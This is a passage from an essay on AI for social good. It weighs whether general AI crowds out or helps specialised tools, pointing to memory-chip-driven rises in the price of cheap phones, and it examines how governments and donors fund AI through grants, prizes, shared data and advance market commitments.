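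Somebody must then act on the answer. Amodei argues that biomedicine has an unusually good record of this, because doctors generally use new treatments once they exist. This is true of many drugs in rich countries, but many people with tuberculosis still go untreated even though drugs can cure it. Amodei does list corruption and weak institutions among the obstacles, and he hopes AI will help governments plan and deliver care better. AI might, for instance, predict which clinics will run out of drugs, but a ministry would still need the money and staff to restock them.

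The Kenyan clinic study supports both sides. A general model reduced clinicians' errors across many illnesses, which would have been hard to do with a collection of specialised tools. But the clinics already had electronic records, trained staff and managers willing to change how people worked.

A dedicated tool could be worth buying even if a general model later replaced it, because of the harm it could prevent in the meantime. At the 2024 rate, tuberculosis would kill more than six million people in five years, and preventing a small fraction of those deaths could justify the tool's price.

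### Memory chips and cheap phones

General AI could also harm neglected uses by taking resources they need. The best evidence of this concerns memory chips, which both data centres and phones need. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the market research firm IDC, long-term supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of all memory capacity. Phone makers have to compete for the rest, and they have little room to absorb higher costs on their cheapest models.

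In December 2026, IDC forecast that manufacturers would ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025 (reported in GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million*, 2026).

| Phones shipped (millions) | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 533 | 180 |
| $200 or more | About 735 | About 773 |
| All phones | About 1,270 | 953 |

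Similar models that cost more than $200 will replace some of the missing cheap phones, which may be why the number of more expensive phones rises slightly. But the total falls by more than 300 million, so many people will have to keep an old phone, buy a used one or go without.

Poorer regions are likely to lose the most. In May, IDC (2026) expected phone shipments in 2026 to fall by 23% in the Middle East and Africa but by only 6.3% in North America, where most phones sold cost more than $800. Manufacturers also plan to raise prices by 10% to 30% in 2027, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). A 30% rise would take a $150 phone to $195, or from about 7.5% to nearly 10% of a year's income per head in sub-Saharan Africa. For an average American, both prices are under 0.3% of a year's income.

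These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) of IDC expected phone shipments to grow by 2% in 2027, but the firm now expects them to fall by 12.6%. Between August and December, IDC's forecast for 2026 improved from a 16.7% fall (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*) to a 14% fall. Counterpoint, a rival firm, expects a smaller overall fall, to about 81 phones in 2027 for every 100 in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026). IDC's figures imply 75.

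Cheap phones matter because many people in poor countries would use health or teaching tools on them. A health worker might photograph a rash, record a cough or ask a chatbot about a dose, and a pupil might practise reading on a parent's phone. Text message services, such as India's monsoon forecasts, would be less affected because they work on the simplest phones. Offline tools could be more affected because they need the phone's own memory. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes.

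Schools will also pay more for computers. Faisal reports that IDC expects PC shipments to fall to 227 million in 2027, the lowest since 2005. In the Rajasthan tutoring programme, nearly all the money went on computers, repairs, staff and training, so cheaper AI would save such a programme little, while more expensive computers could noticeably raise its costs.

The damage to users should come more slowly than the fall in sales, because people keep phones for years. Suppose a region has 400 million phones that each last four years, so buyers replace 100 million a year. If sales fall by 23%, to 77 million, each phone would have to last 5.2 years to keep the same number in use. Repairs and second-hand imports would help maintain that number. The forecast gives good reason to expect fewer affordable phones, but nobody has yet shown that fewer patients get care or fewer children learn as a result.

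Amodei cites mobile phones as a technology that spread quickly in sub-Saharan Africa through markets, without philanthropy, and hopes that AI-accelerated technologies will spread in the same way. The shortage is especially awkward for his argument because demand for AI is now pushing up the price of phones. In February, Popal and Jeronimo expected phones under $100, a market of 171 million devices, to become "permanently uneconomical" because memory prices were unlikely to return to their old level.

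Competition for the processors that train AI is less of a threat to small specialised models. Doubling the chip price would add about $180,000 to the cost of the final training of a weather model like FourCastNet 3, which could strain a university's budget but would hardly stop a national weather service from training one.

### People, electricity and attention

The evidence for the other three channels is much weaker. According to 凤凰网's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”* (2026), a competitor hired two of Google's best-known AI researchers in June 2026. One was John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. If Jumper now works on chatbots, protein research has lost a leading scientist, but his new job could equally involve biology. Hassabis responded that DeepMind still had the industry's broadest research team.

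The number of AI researchers isn't fixed, either. Papers on topics other than language models nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Stanford HAI reports that AI engineering skills are growing fastest in the United Arab Emirates, Chile and South Africa. High salaries at the leading laboratories probably still make it harder for a hospital or weather service to hire people, but testing this would require comparing job offers, salaries and unfilled posts, not just counting researchers.

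The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but they run on local electricity that a clinic in Malawi couldn't have used. The emissions from generating that electricity do cross borders. AI could also raise bills for hospitals and schools on the same grid as data centres, or delay power projects elsewhere if data centres buy up the available turbines and transformers. These two effects are plausible but remain conjecture without evidence from particular grids or equipment orders.

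Attention may matter more, because the argument for general intelligence can discourage other work. If investors and ministries believe that a chatbot will soon do everything, they have a reason to postpone buying or building specialised tools. James reports that investors are wary of competing with the leading AI companies, which is consistent with this. But funding for specialised start-ups has stayed stable, so any such effect hasn't visibly reduced it overall. Investors might also be right to avoid some of these products.

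### How general AI helps specialised work

General AI also makes specialised projects cheaper. Coding agents can build small models, and the price of using AI has fallen quickly. Earlier studies cited by Stanford HAI found that software developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more code changes. Customer support workers resolved 14% to 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained 30% to 35%. If the same is true of programmers, a charity with two junior developers might gain proportionately more than a large technology company. However, in one early-2025 trial, experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI, although the researchers later concluded that newer tools had probably made developers faster.

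Doctors in several hospital systems who used AI to write up their notes reported spending up to 83% less time on them. Clinics where one clinician sees a hundred patients a day may need this help most, although those with paper records would first have to change how they work.

Hardware built for one large market can help smaller ones, as video-game chips did for neural networks. Weather models now use the chips that AI companies buy for chatbots. Memory makers might likewise expand their factories to serve data centres and later have chips to spare for phones. Faisal reports that IDC expects no relief until late 2028, so this benefit would come too late for a health programme that must buy phones next year.

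Freely available software spreads some of the gains too. Stanford HAI finds that developers outside the United States and Europe now contribute more to open-source AI projects than European developers do, and are approaching the American level. They have produced models and tests for more languages. They can start from general models that others have paid to train, but they still choose which local problems to work on.

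### Telling spillover from crowding out

The phone shortage offers a better test than a falling share of money or papers, which can't distinguish the two effects. Researchers could track new users of a free health app that works in many countries, comparing places where most phones used to cost under $200 with places where few did. If new users fell by 30% in the first group and 5% in the second, the 25-percentage-point difference would be evidence of crowding out. This assumes that use was following similar trends in both groups before the shortage and that nothing else changed differently between them.

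Researchers could test for spillover from general models by comparing languages. If a new model improves greatly in Hausa but not in a neighbouring language, a health or tutoring service that uses it should get better results among Hausa speakers, without new spending on a specialised tool. Researchers would have to measure whether patients get the correct treatment or children learn to read, since benchmark scores could rise without improving either.

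Both effects could occur at once. A health worker may get better advice from each new model while fewer of her patients can afford a phone. To find the net effect, researchers would need to count everyone the service was meant to reach, including people who never managed to use it.

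## How governments and donors steer AI towards social problems

Governments and donors can pay for AI that no investor would fund. In the entry model, a screening tool that society would value at $500 million never gets built because its developer would lose $5 million on it. A ministry or charity could easily cover that loss, but would have to choose this tool over every other use of its money. Since 2025, the largest funders have announced very different choices and have spent only part of the money for them.

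### What governments have chosen

The White House announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the effort, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Several federal agencies contribute to the $5 billion program (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from 342 institutions. The largest sum reported by the Indian news agency ANI was $60 million for nuclear energy, where AI is supposed to make plants safer and cheaper to build (*US DOE Unveils 278 AI-Driven Science Projects Under Genesis Mission*, 2026). By October there were 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

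The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) groups the July projects under energy, discovery science and national security. Health and education are missing, as expected for an energy department, though patients may still benefit from a discovery in chemistry. The programme could take money from other research, but Zhang writes that Darío Gil, who runs it, denies reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Outsiders could check this by comparing the department's other science grants before and after November 2025.

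China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030 in six broad areas, including science, industry and public welfare. In November 2025 the National Health Commission added a goal for AI to assist diagnosis and treatment in nearly all primary care by 2030. AI Plus has no single budget, so ministries, provinces and companies have to find the money. Such targets can push AI into rural clinics that no company would otherwise serve, but officials can meet them by installing software that doctors then ignore. Similarly, almost every student in the Tennessee schools tried the Khanmigo tutor, but few used it much.

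The European Commission adopted its Apply AI strategy in October 2025, with about €1 billion for ten industries and the public sector, or about €90 million each if split equally. Its health measures include screening centres that use AI. The money comes from existing EU programmes, so extra spending on AI in hospitals probably leaves less for other work in those programmes.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the global AI summits to be held in a developing country. Its themes included social good and wider access to computing, and more than 80 countries and organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration. The largest sums, however, were for infrastructure rather than social good. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said companies had pledged more than $250 billion for infrastructure, about 200 times the $1.2 billion the government had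 approved in 2024 for its five-year IndiaAI Mission. Companies may take many years to build the promised data centres, or may never build them, and can rent them to the highest bidder.

### What donors have chosen

The Gates Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). That $500 million a year is about 6% of the foundation's support for all causes, which came to more than $8 billion in 2024 (allAfrica, 2026, *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?*). The money could still matter a great deal to neglected diseases. If private investment in health AI followed the pattern of earlier health research, 26 diseases of poverty would get about $360 million a year. Half of the foundation's yearly AI spending would add 70% to that.

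The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000 in January 2026. They want to bring AI to 1,000 primary care clinics and surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The $50 million budget averages $50,000 per clinic, but part of it is OpenAI's technology and technical support, so clinics will get less than that in cash. The foundation began a larger, $200 million partnership with Anthropic a few months later, according to *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA* (Rinaldi, 2026).

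OpenAI's own foundation has far more money on paper. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made the foundation the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. It has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI. As of December 2025, it had not said how fast it would pay this out, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025).

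The OpenAI Foundation has since sped up its giving. It awarded about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 its chair, Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, promised at least $1 billion over the following year. By December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The approved sum is at most 4% of the $25 billion, and less if it includes grants for jobs and community programmes. The foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it isn't bound by the American rule that generally requires those to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which here would be more than $8 billion. It also can't easily sell so many shares in an unlisted company, and a new organisation giving away $8 billion in a year would probably waste a lot of it.

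Taylor listed three health programmes: Alzheimer's disease, public datasets, and deadly or burdensome diseases that get too little funding. In April, Trefethen announced in *AI for Alzheimer's* that the foundation was finalising more than $100 million for Alzheimer's research at six institutions. The foundation launched the dataset programme in September with more than $125 million. The plan for underfunded diseases began with a workshop and had not become a separate programme by mid-September.

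Alzheimer's is a reasonable choice based on need. WHO estimates that dementia killed 1.8 million people in 2021, more than tuberculosis kills in a year. But a company with an effective drug would have a patent and millions of well-insured customers, so the main obstacle is the science rather than a lack of paying patients. Donors can help with hard science too, but that isn't what keeps the screening tool off the market.

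Current AI, a non-profit that began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, wants to build free, public alternatives to the large companies' models. It started with $400 million in commitments and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Commitments still totalled $400 million in July 2026, according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French government provides $100 million of this, and the other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and Salesforce, according to *Current AI quiere ser la web pública de la IA* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Current AI has shown Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations built in seven weeks, and an offline device for 22 Indian languages.

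| Programme | Announced | Money | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | November 2025 | $5 billion | 297 projects selected by October |
| AI Plus, China | August 2025 | No single budget | Targets for 2027 and 2030 |
| Apply AI, EU | October 2025 | About €1 billion | Draws on existing EU programmes |
| India AI Impact Summit | February 2026 | Over $250 billion in company pledges | Pledges, mainly for infrastructure |
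| Gates Foundation | September 2026 | At least $1 billion | Planned over two years |
| Horizon 1000 | January 2026 | $50 million, partly in kind | Launched, with Rwanda first |
| OpenAI Foundation | October 2025 | $25 billion | $1 billion approved for all programmes, hundreds of millions paid |
| Current AI | February 2025 | $400 million committed | First products shown in July |

The total of the money column would be meaningless because the column mixes spending on private data centres with charity, and cash with software that donors price themselves.

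### Shared data and computing

What a funder buys matters as much as how much it spends, because different projects are stuck for different reasons. Many lack data, and the best precedent for solving that is the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of protein structures. It opened in 1971 with seven structures. Laboratories around the world added theirs over the next five decades, and Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 of them. Working out a structure in the laboratory costs roughly $100,000 on average:

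170,000 × $100,000 = $17 billion

No company would have spent that much on training data for a method that might fail. Governments and charities had already paid for the structures because biologists wanted them for their own work. Journals and funders then required scientists to deposit their results. This rule cost very little and was probably as important as the funding.

Developers also had a trustworthy test. Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked teams to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers. AlphaFold 2's clear win in 2020 persuaded biologists because the test was blind.

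The OpenAI Foundation wants to repeat this for other problems. In *Public Data for Health*, which describes the foundation's dataset grants, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue that some very valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. One grant goes to OpenADMET, which will measure how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules and run blind contests like CASP. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because developers can't predict how the body will absorb and distribute them. Another grant will test whether CTD Commons can acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, including letters from the FDA. Companies have little reason to publish these files, though doing so could keep competitors from repeating their failures.

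Health records are harder to share than protein data, because patients have a right to privacy and hospitals describe the same illness in different ways. A shared archive can also perpetuate neglect, because if American hospitals supply most of the scans, developers will find it easiest to build tools for American patients. American cuts to research funding in Africa would worsen this imbalance.

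Computing is easier to provide. Under the IndiaAI Mission, approved users can rent chips from a pool of about 38,000 for roughly 75 cents an hour. At that price, the 90,000 chip-hours used to build the weather model FourCastNet 3 would cost about $68,000, compared with $180,000 at $2 an hour. That saving would matter to a university but hardly to a screening programme that spends most of its money on local testing and staff training, because cheap chips lower the cost of building a model but not of adapting it.

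Companies including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the Genesis Mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Credits let scientists start work at once, but they usually cost the giver less than their list price. A laboratory that builds its software around one company's tools may also find it expensive to switch when the credits run out.

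### Grants and prizes

A grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed. This suits small teams, which can't wait years for revenue, and work with no product at the end, such as collecting test cases. But the donor carries the risk and has to judge proposals from people who know much more about the project. A grant can also end just when a working tool needs money for repairs and support. The OpenAI Foundation's $50 million fund for 163 American non-profits partly avoids the need to judge projects from outside, because recipients can spend the money as they like.

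Cuéllar and colleagues propose 18 milestones to guide AI research towards the public good. To help reach them, they recommend research centres and prizes, which pay only for results. One precedent they cite is the self-driving contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose car could drive itself about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. The best car travelled less than eight miles. DARPA raised the prize to $2 million, and the following year five cars finished a similar course, with Stanford University's car winning.

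When DARPA offered a prize for a desert race between driverless cars, it didn't have to guess which team or method would work, and the teams together spent much more than the prize. But DARPA could define winning in one sentence. "Improve care for depression" is harder to define, and a funder who uses a benchmark score instead may get a high score without better care. Teams also need other funding until they win. And a prize rewards a demonstration, while a health ministry needs a product that still works three years later. Even after the desert race, it took more than ten years for robot taxis to carry paying passengers.

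Governments can go further and become the first customer. Cuéllar and colleagues note that the American Apollo and Minuteman missile programmes used over 95% of all chips made in 1965. Manufacturers learned to make chips more cheaply by filling those orders, then sold them to other buyers. The American government bought the chips for its own use, but a donor can create the same kind of demand on behalf of people who can't pay.

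### Promising to buy a product that works

In an advance market commitment, donors promise to buy or subsidize a product if someone makes one that meets a published standard. Economists, notably Michael Kremer, proposed the idea for vaccines that poor countries needed but couldn't afford.

Five governments and the Gates Foundation tried it on pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. They pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the first supply contracts followed in 2010. A manufacturer promised to supply a fixed number of doses each year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, donors added $3.50 to the price of the early doses. The manufacturer's share of the $1.5 billion depended on its share of a target of 200 million doses a year. For a company that promised 30 million:

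30 million ÷ 200 million = 15%

15% of $1.5 billion = $225 million

$225 million ÷ $3.50 = 64 million doses with the extra payment

The company therefore earned $7 a dose on about a fifth of its 300 million doses and at most $3.50 on the rest. The extra payment helped it recover the cost of new factories, and the price cap kept the vaccine affordable after the extra money ran out.

In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report that the vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The commitment's own effect is harder to determine, because GSK and Pfizer, the first two suppliers, had nearly finished their vaccines before the contracts existed and were going to sell them in rich countries anyway. Critics therefore say that donors rewarded two large companies for research they had already done. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical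 charity, also thought the price of $10.50 per child (three doses at $3.50) was too high and campaigned for $5.

Defenders reply that the commitment was meant to speed up supply as well as research. Kremer, Levin and Snyder compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. This comparison can't settle the matter, because the vaccines also differed in price, supply and countries' interest in them. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, won WHO approval in 2019 and charged $2 a dose. That looks like a success for the commitment, though the Serum Institute also had help from the Gates Foundation and the non-profit PATH.

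The pilot is better evidence about bringing a nearly finished product to poor countries than about starting new research. For the screening tool that is the more relevant lesson, since a general model already exists and somebody has to adapt it. The tool costs $15 million to adapt and would earn $10 million, so with a guaranteed $5 million its developer would only break even, and donors would have to offer somewhat more. They would also have to allow for failure. Suppose the developer must spend the $15 million first and the tool has a 50% chance of passing its test. If P is the promised payment, the developer breaks even when

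0.5 × ($10 million + P) = $15 million

which makes P $20 million. Donors would pay that half the time and nothing otherwise, or $10 million on average. An upfront grant of $10 million would also let the developer break even, because the expected revenue is $5 million. On average the two cost the same. With the grant, donors lose their money if the tool fails. With the commitment, the developer loses its own, so it has more reason to drop a bad project early, but a small company may be unable to raise $15 million on the strength of a promise.

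Donors must also decide what triggers payment. If a developer expected to earn $1 from each of ten million patients, donors could add 50 cents for each patient screened. They would then pay nothing for a tool that nobody used. But if clinics screened only six million people, perhaps because a ministry had failed to train its nurses, the developer would collect $9 million and lose $6 million. The vaccine contracts split this risk by guaranteeing some purchases in the first three years.

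A contract to pay for AI software that meets a set standard would differ from one for vaccines. Extra copies of software need no factory, so the scarce capacity is in local testing and support. But a tool that passed the test may perform worse after an update, so the contract would have to pay for repeated tests. The standard can be open to any type of AI. A chatbot that reads X-rays well enough could earn the payment just as a dedicated program could, so donors wouldn't need to predict which type will succeed.

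### COVID-19 and the limits of speed

Health researchers quickly switched to studying COVID-19 during the pandemic, and AI researchers joined them almost at once. Many tried to detect the disease on chest X-rays or CT scans because laboratory tests were scarce.

For their review, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) found 2,212 papers and preprints from roughly the first nine months of 2020. Only 62 met their basic quality standards, and none of the models in them was ready for clinical use. A wider review by Wynants and colleagues in the BMJ had covered 232 prediction models by early 2021 and picked out two as promising, neither of which analysed images.

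The most common problem was the data. Hospitals couldn't share scans quickly, so developers used whatever they could find online. Some public datasets included scans from others, so a developer who combined them could put the same patient's scan in both the training and the test data. Several teams used X-rays of children aged one to five with ordinary pneumonia as their examples of patients without COVID-19, while their COVID-19 patients were adults. A model trained on those images can score 100% by distinguishing adults from children, but in a clinic for adults it would classify every patient as having COVID-19.

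Other models relied on equally useless clues. Seriously ill patients are often scanned lying down, so a model may learn to recognise the position instead of the disease. If one hospital had more severe cases, a model may also learn to recognise the lettering that hospital prints on its images. Many teams never tested their models on patients from a different hospital, which would have exposed these mistakes.

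*Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (Heaven, 2021) reports two further explanations from researchers. AI specialists often lacked the medical knowledge to notice flaws in the data, and medical researchers lacked the mathematical skills to correct for those flaws. Academics also get more credit for building a new model than for checking someone else's, so hundreds of teams built similar models separately instead of improving a few together.

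Britain's RECOVERY trial showed that urgent research could be reliable. It began in March 2020 and used one simple protocol in more than 170 hospitals. By June it had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among Covid patients on ventilators by about a third. The imaging teams had no common protocol and no blind test like CASP. Funders could have paid for both before the pandemic, though neither would have attracted much attention then.

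### Who should choose

Donors can act quickly because few people can stop them. The OpenAI Foundation had $14 million on hand and, less than two years later, had approved $1 billion in grants, while an American school district may need a year to buy one program. The philosopher Rob Reich, in *Just Giving* (2018), finds this power hard to reconcile with democracy because foundations get tax breaks but don't answer to voters or customers. But he thinks this freedom can justify foundations if they use it for long, risky experiments that elected governments avoid.

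Bill Gates argued in Rwanda that bringing AI to Africa only after rich countries have benefited would deepen inequality in health, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). This is a serious argument, because new medicines have often reached poor countries years late. It is strongest for tools already tested on similar patients, since early users are more exposed to errors that have not yet been fixed.

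Critics suspect that donors choose problems that suit AI or make for good presentations. Rinaldi asks whether AI is what global health needs while cuts in foreign aid are closing thousands of clinics. Drones that deliver blood in Rwanda save lives where the roads are bad, but they need clinics to deliver to, and some of those clinics are about to close. The Gates Foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, answers that AI is meant to add to ordinary spending on health and schools, not to replace it. He told Bishop that AI can't make up for the billions governments have cut. The foundation's budget supports his claim, since about 94% of its giving is for other things. The choice is harder for a ministry with no spare money, because staff who install a donor's software have less time for their other work.

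Donors also have a reason to advertise success. According to Rinaldi, the foundation says one tool raised the accuracy of diagnoses by 16% in Kenyan clinics. The tool seems to be AI Consult, whose users made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, a smaller improvement. If clinicians had been wrong in 30% of visits, 16% fewer errors would raise accuracy from 70% to about 75%, a relative increase of about 7%. Someone may have introduced the mistake when retelling the result, but ministries that read only the announcement would still expect too much.

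Companies have a more direct interest. OpenAI helps to pay for clinics that will learn to work with its models, and its foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. In their defence, these companies make some of the best models, and a clinic that keeps its own records and test cases can switch to another company's later. American non-profits that receive the foundation's grants can use any company's product, or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). But that fund covers only the United States and is about 5% of what the foundation approved in eight months.

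People affected by a problem often want something different from what researchers offer. The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on research priorities. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) compared those priorities with registered trials. Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted studied, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. Patients and clinicians more often asked about therapy, education and other forms of care. AI developers could easily make the same mistake. Most papers on AI agents for social good don't name a place where people would use the system.

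TIC's en la Web reports a related complaint from Ayah Bdeir, who runs Current AI, that large companies add languages to their models regardless of consent or context. For some indigenous languages, the training text includes Bible translations by missionaries. A community might welcome a health chatbot in its language but object to its being trained on these translations.

Consultation takes time and favours groups that already have an organisation and someone to send to meetings. Patients know which problems trouble them, but they can't be expected to know whether gradient boosting or a chatbot would solve them. Governments have a better claim to speak for everyone, and India's agriculture ministry served the public well when it sent monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers. But the American government chose to focus on nuclear energy and national security, and voters in rich countries have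 little reason to demand AI for tuberculosis.

An advance market commitment could divide the decisions about an AI tool among several groups. Patients, nurses and the health ministry would write the standard, including which errors they could tolerate and which languages and phones the tool must work with. Developers would choose how to meet the standard, and independent testers would decide who had met it. Donors would still choose which disease gets a contract, the choice their critics most want to share.
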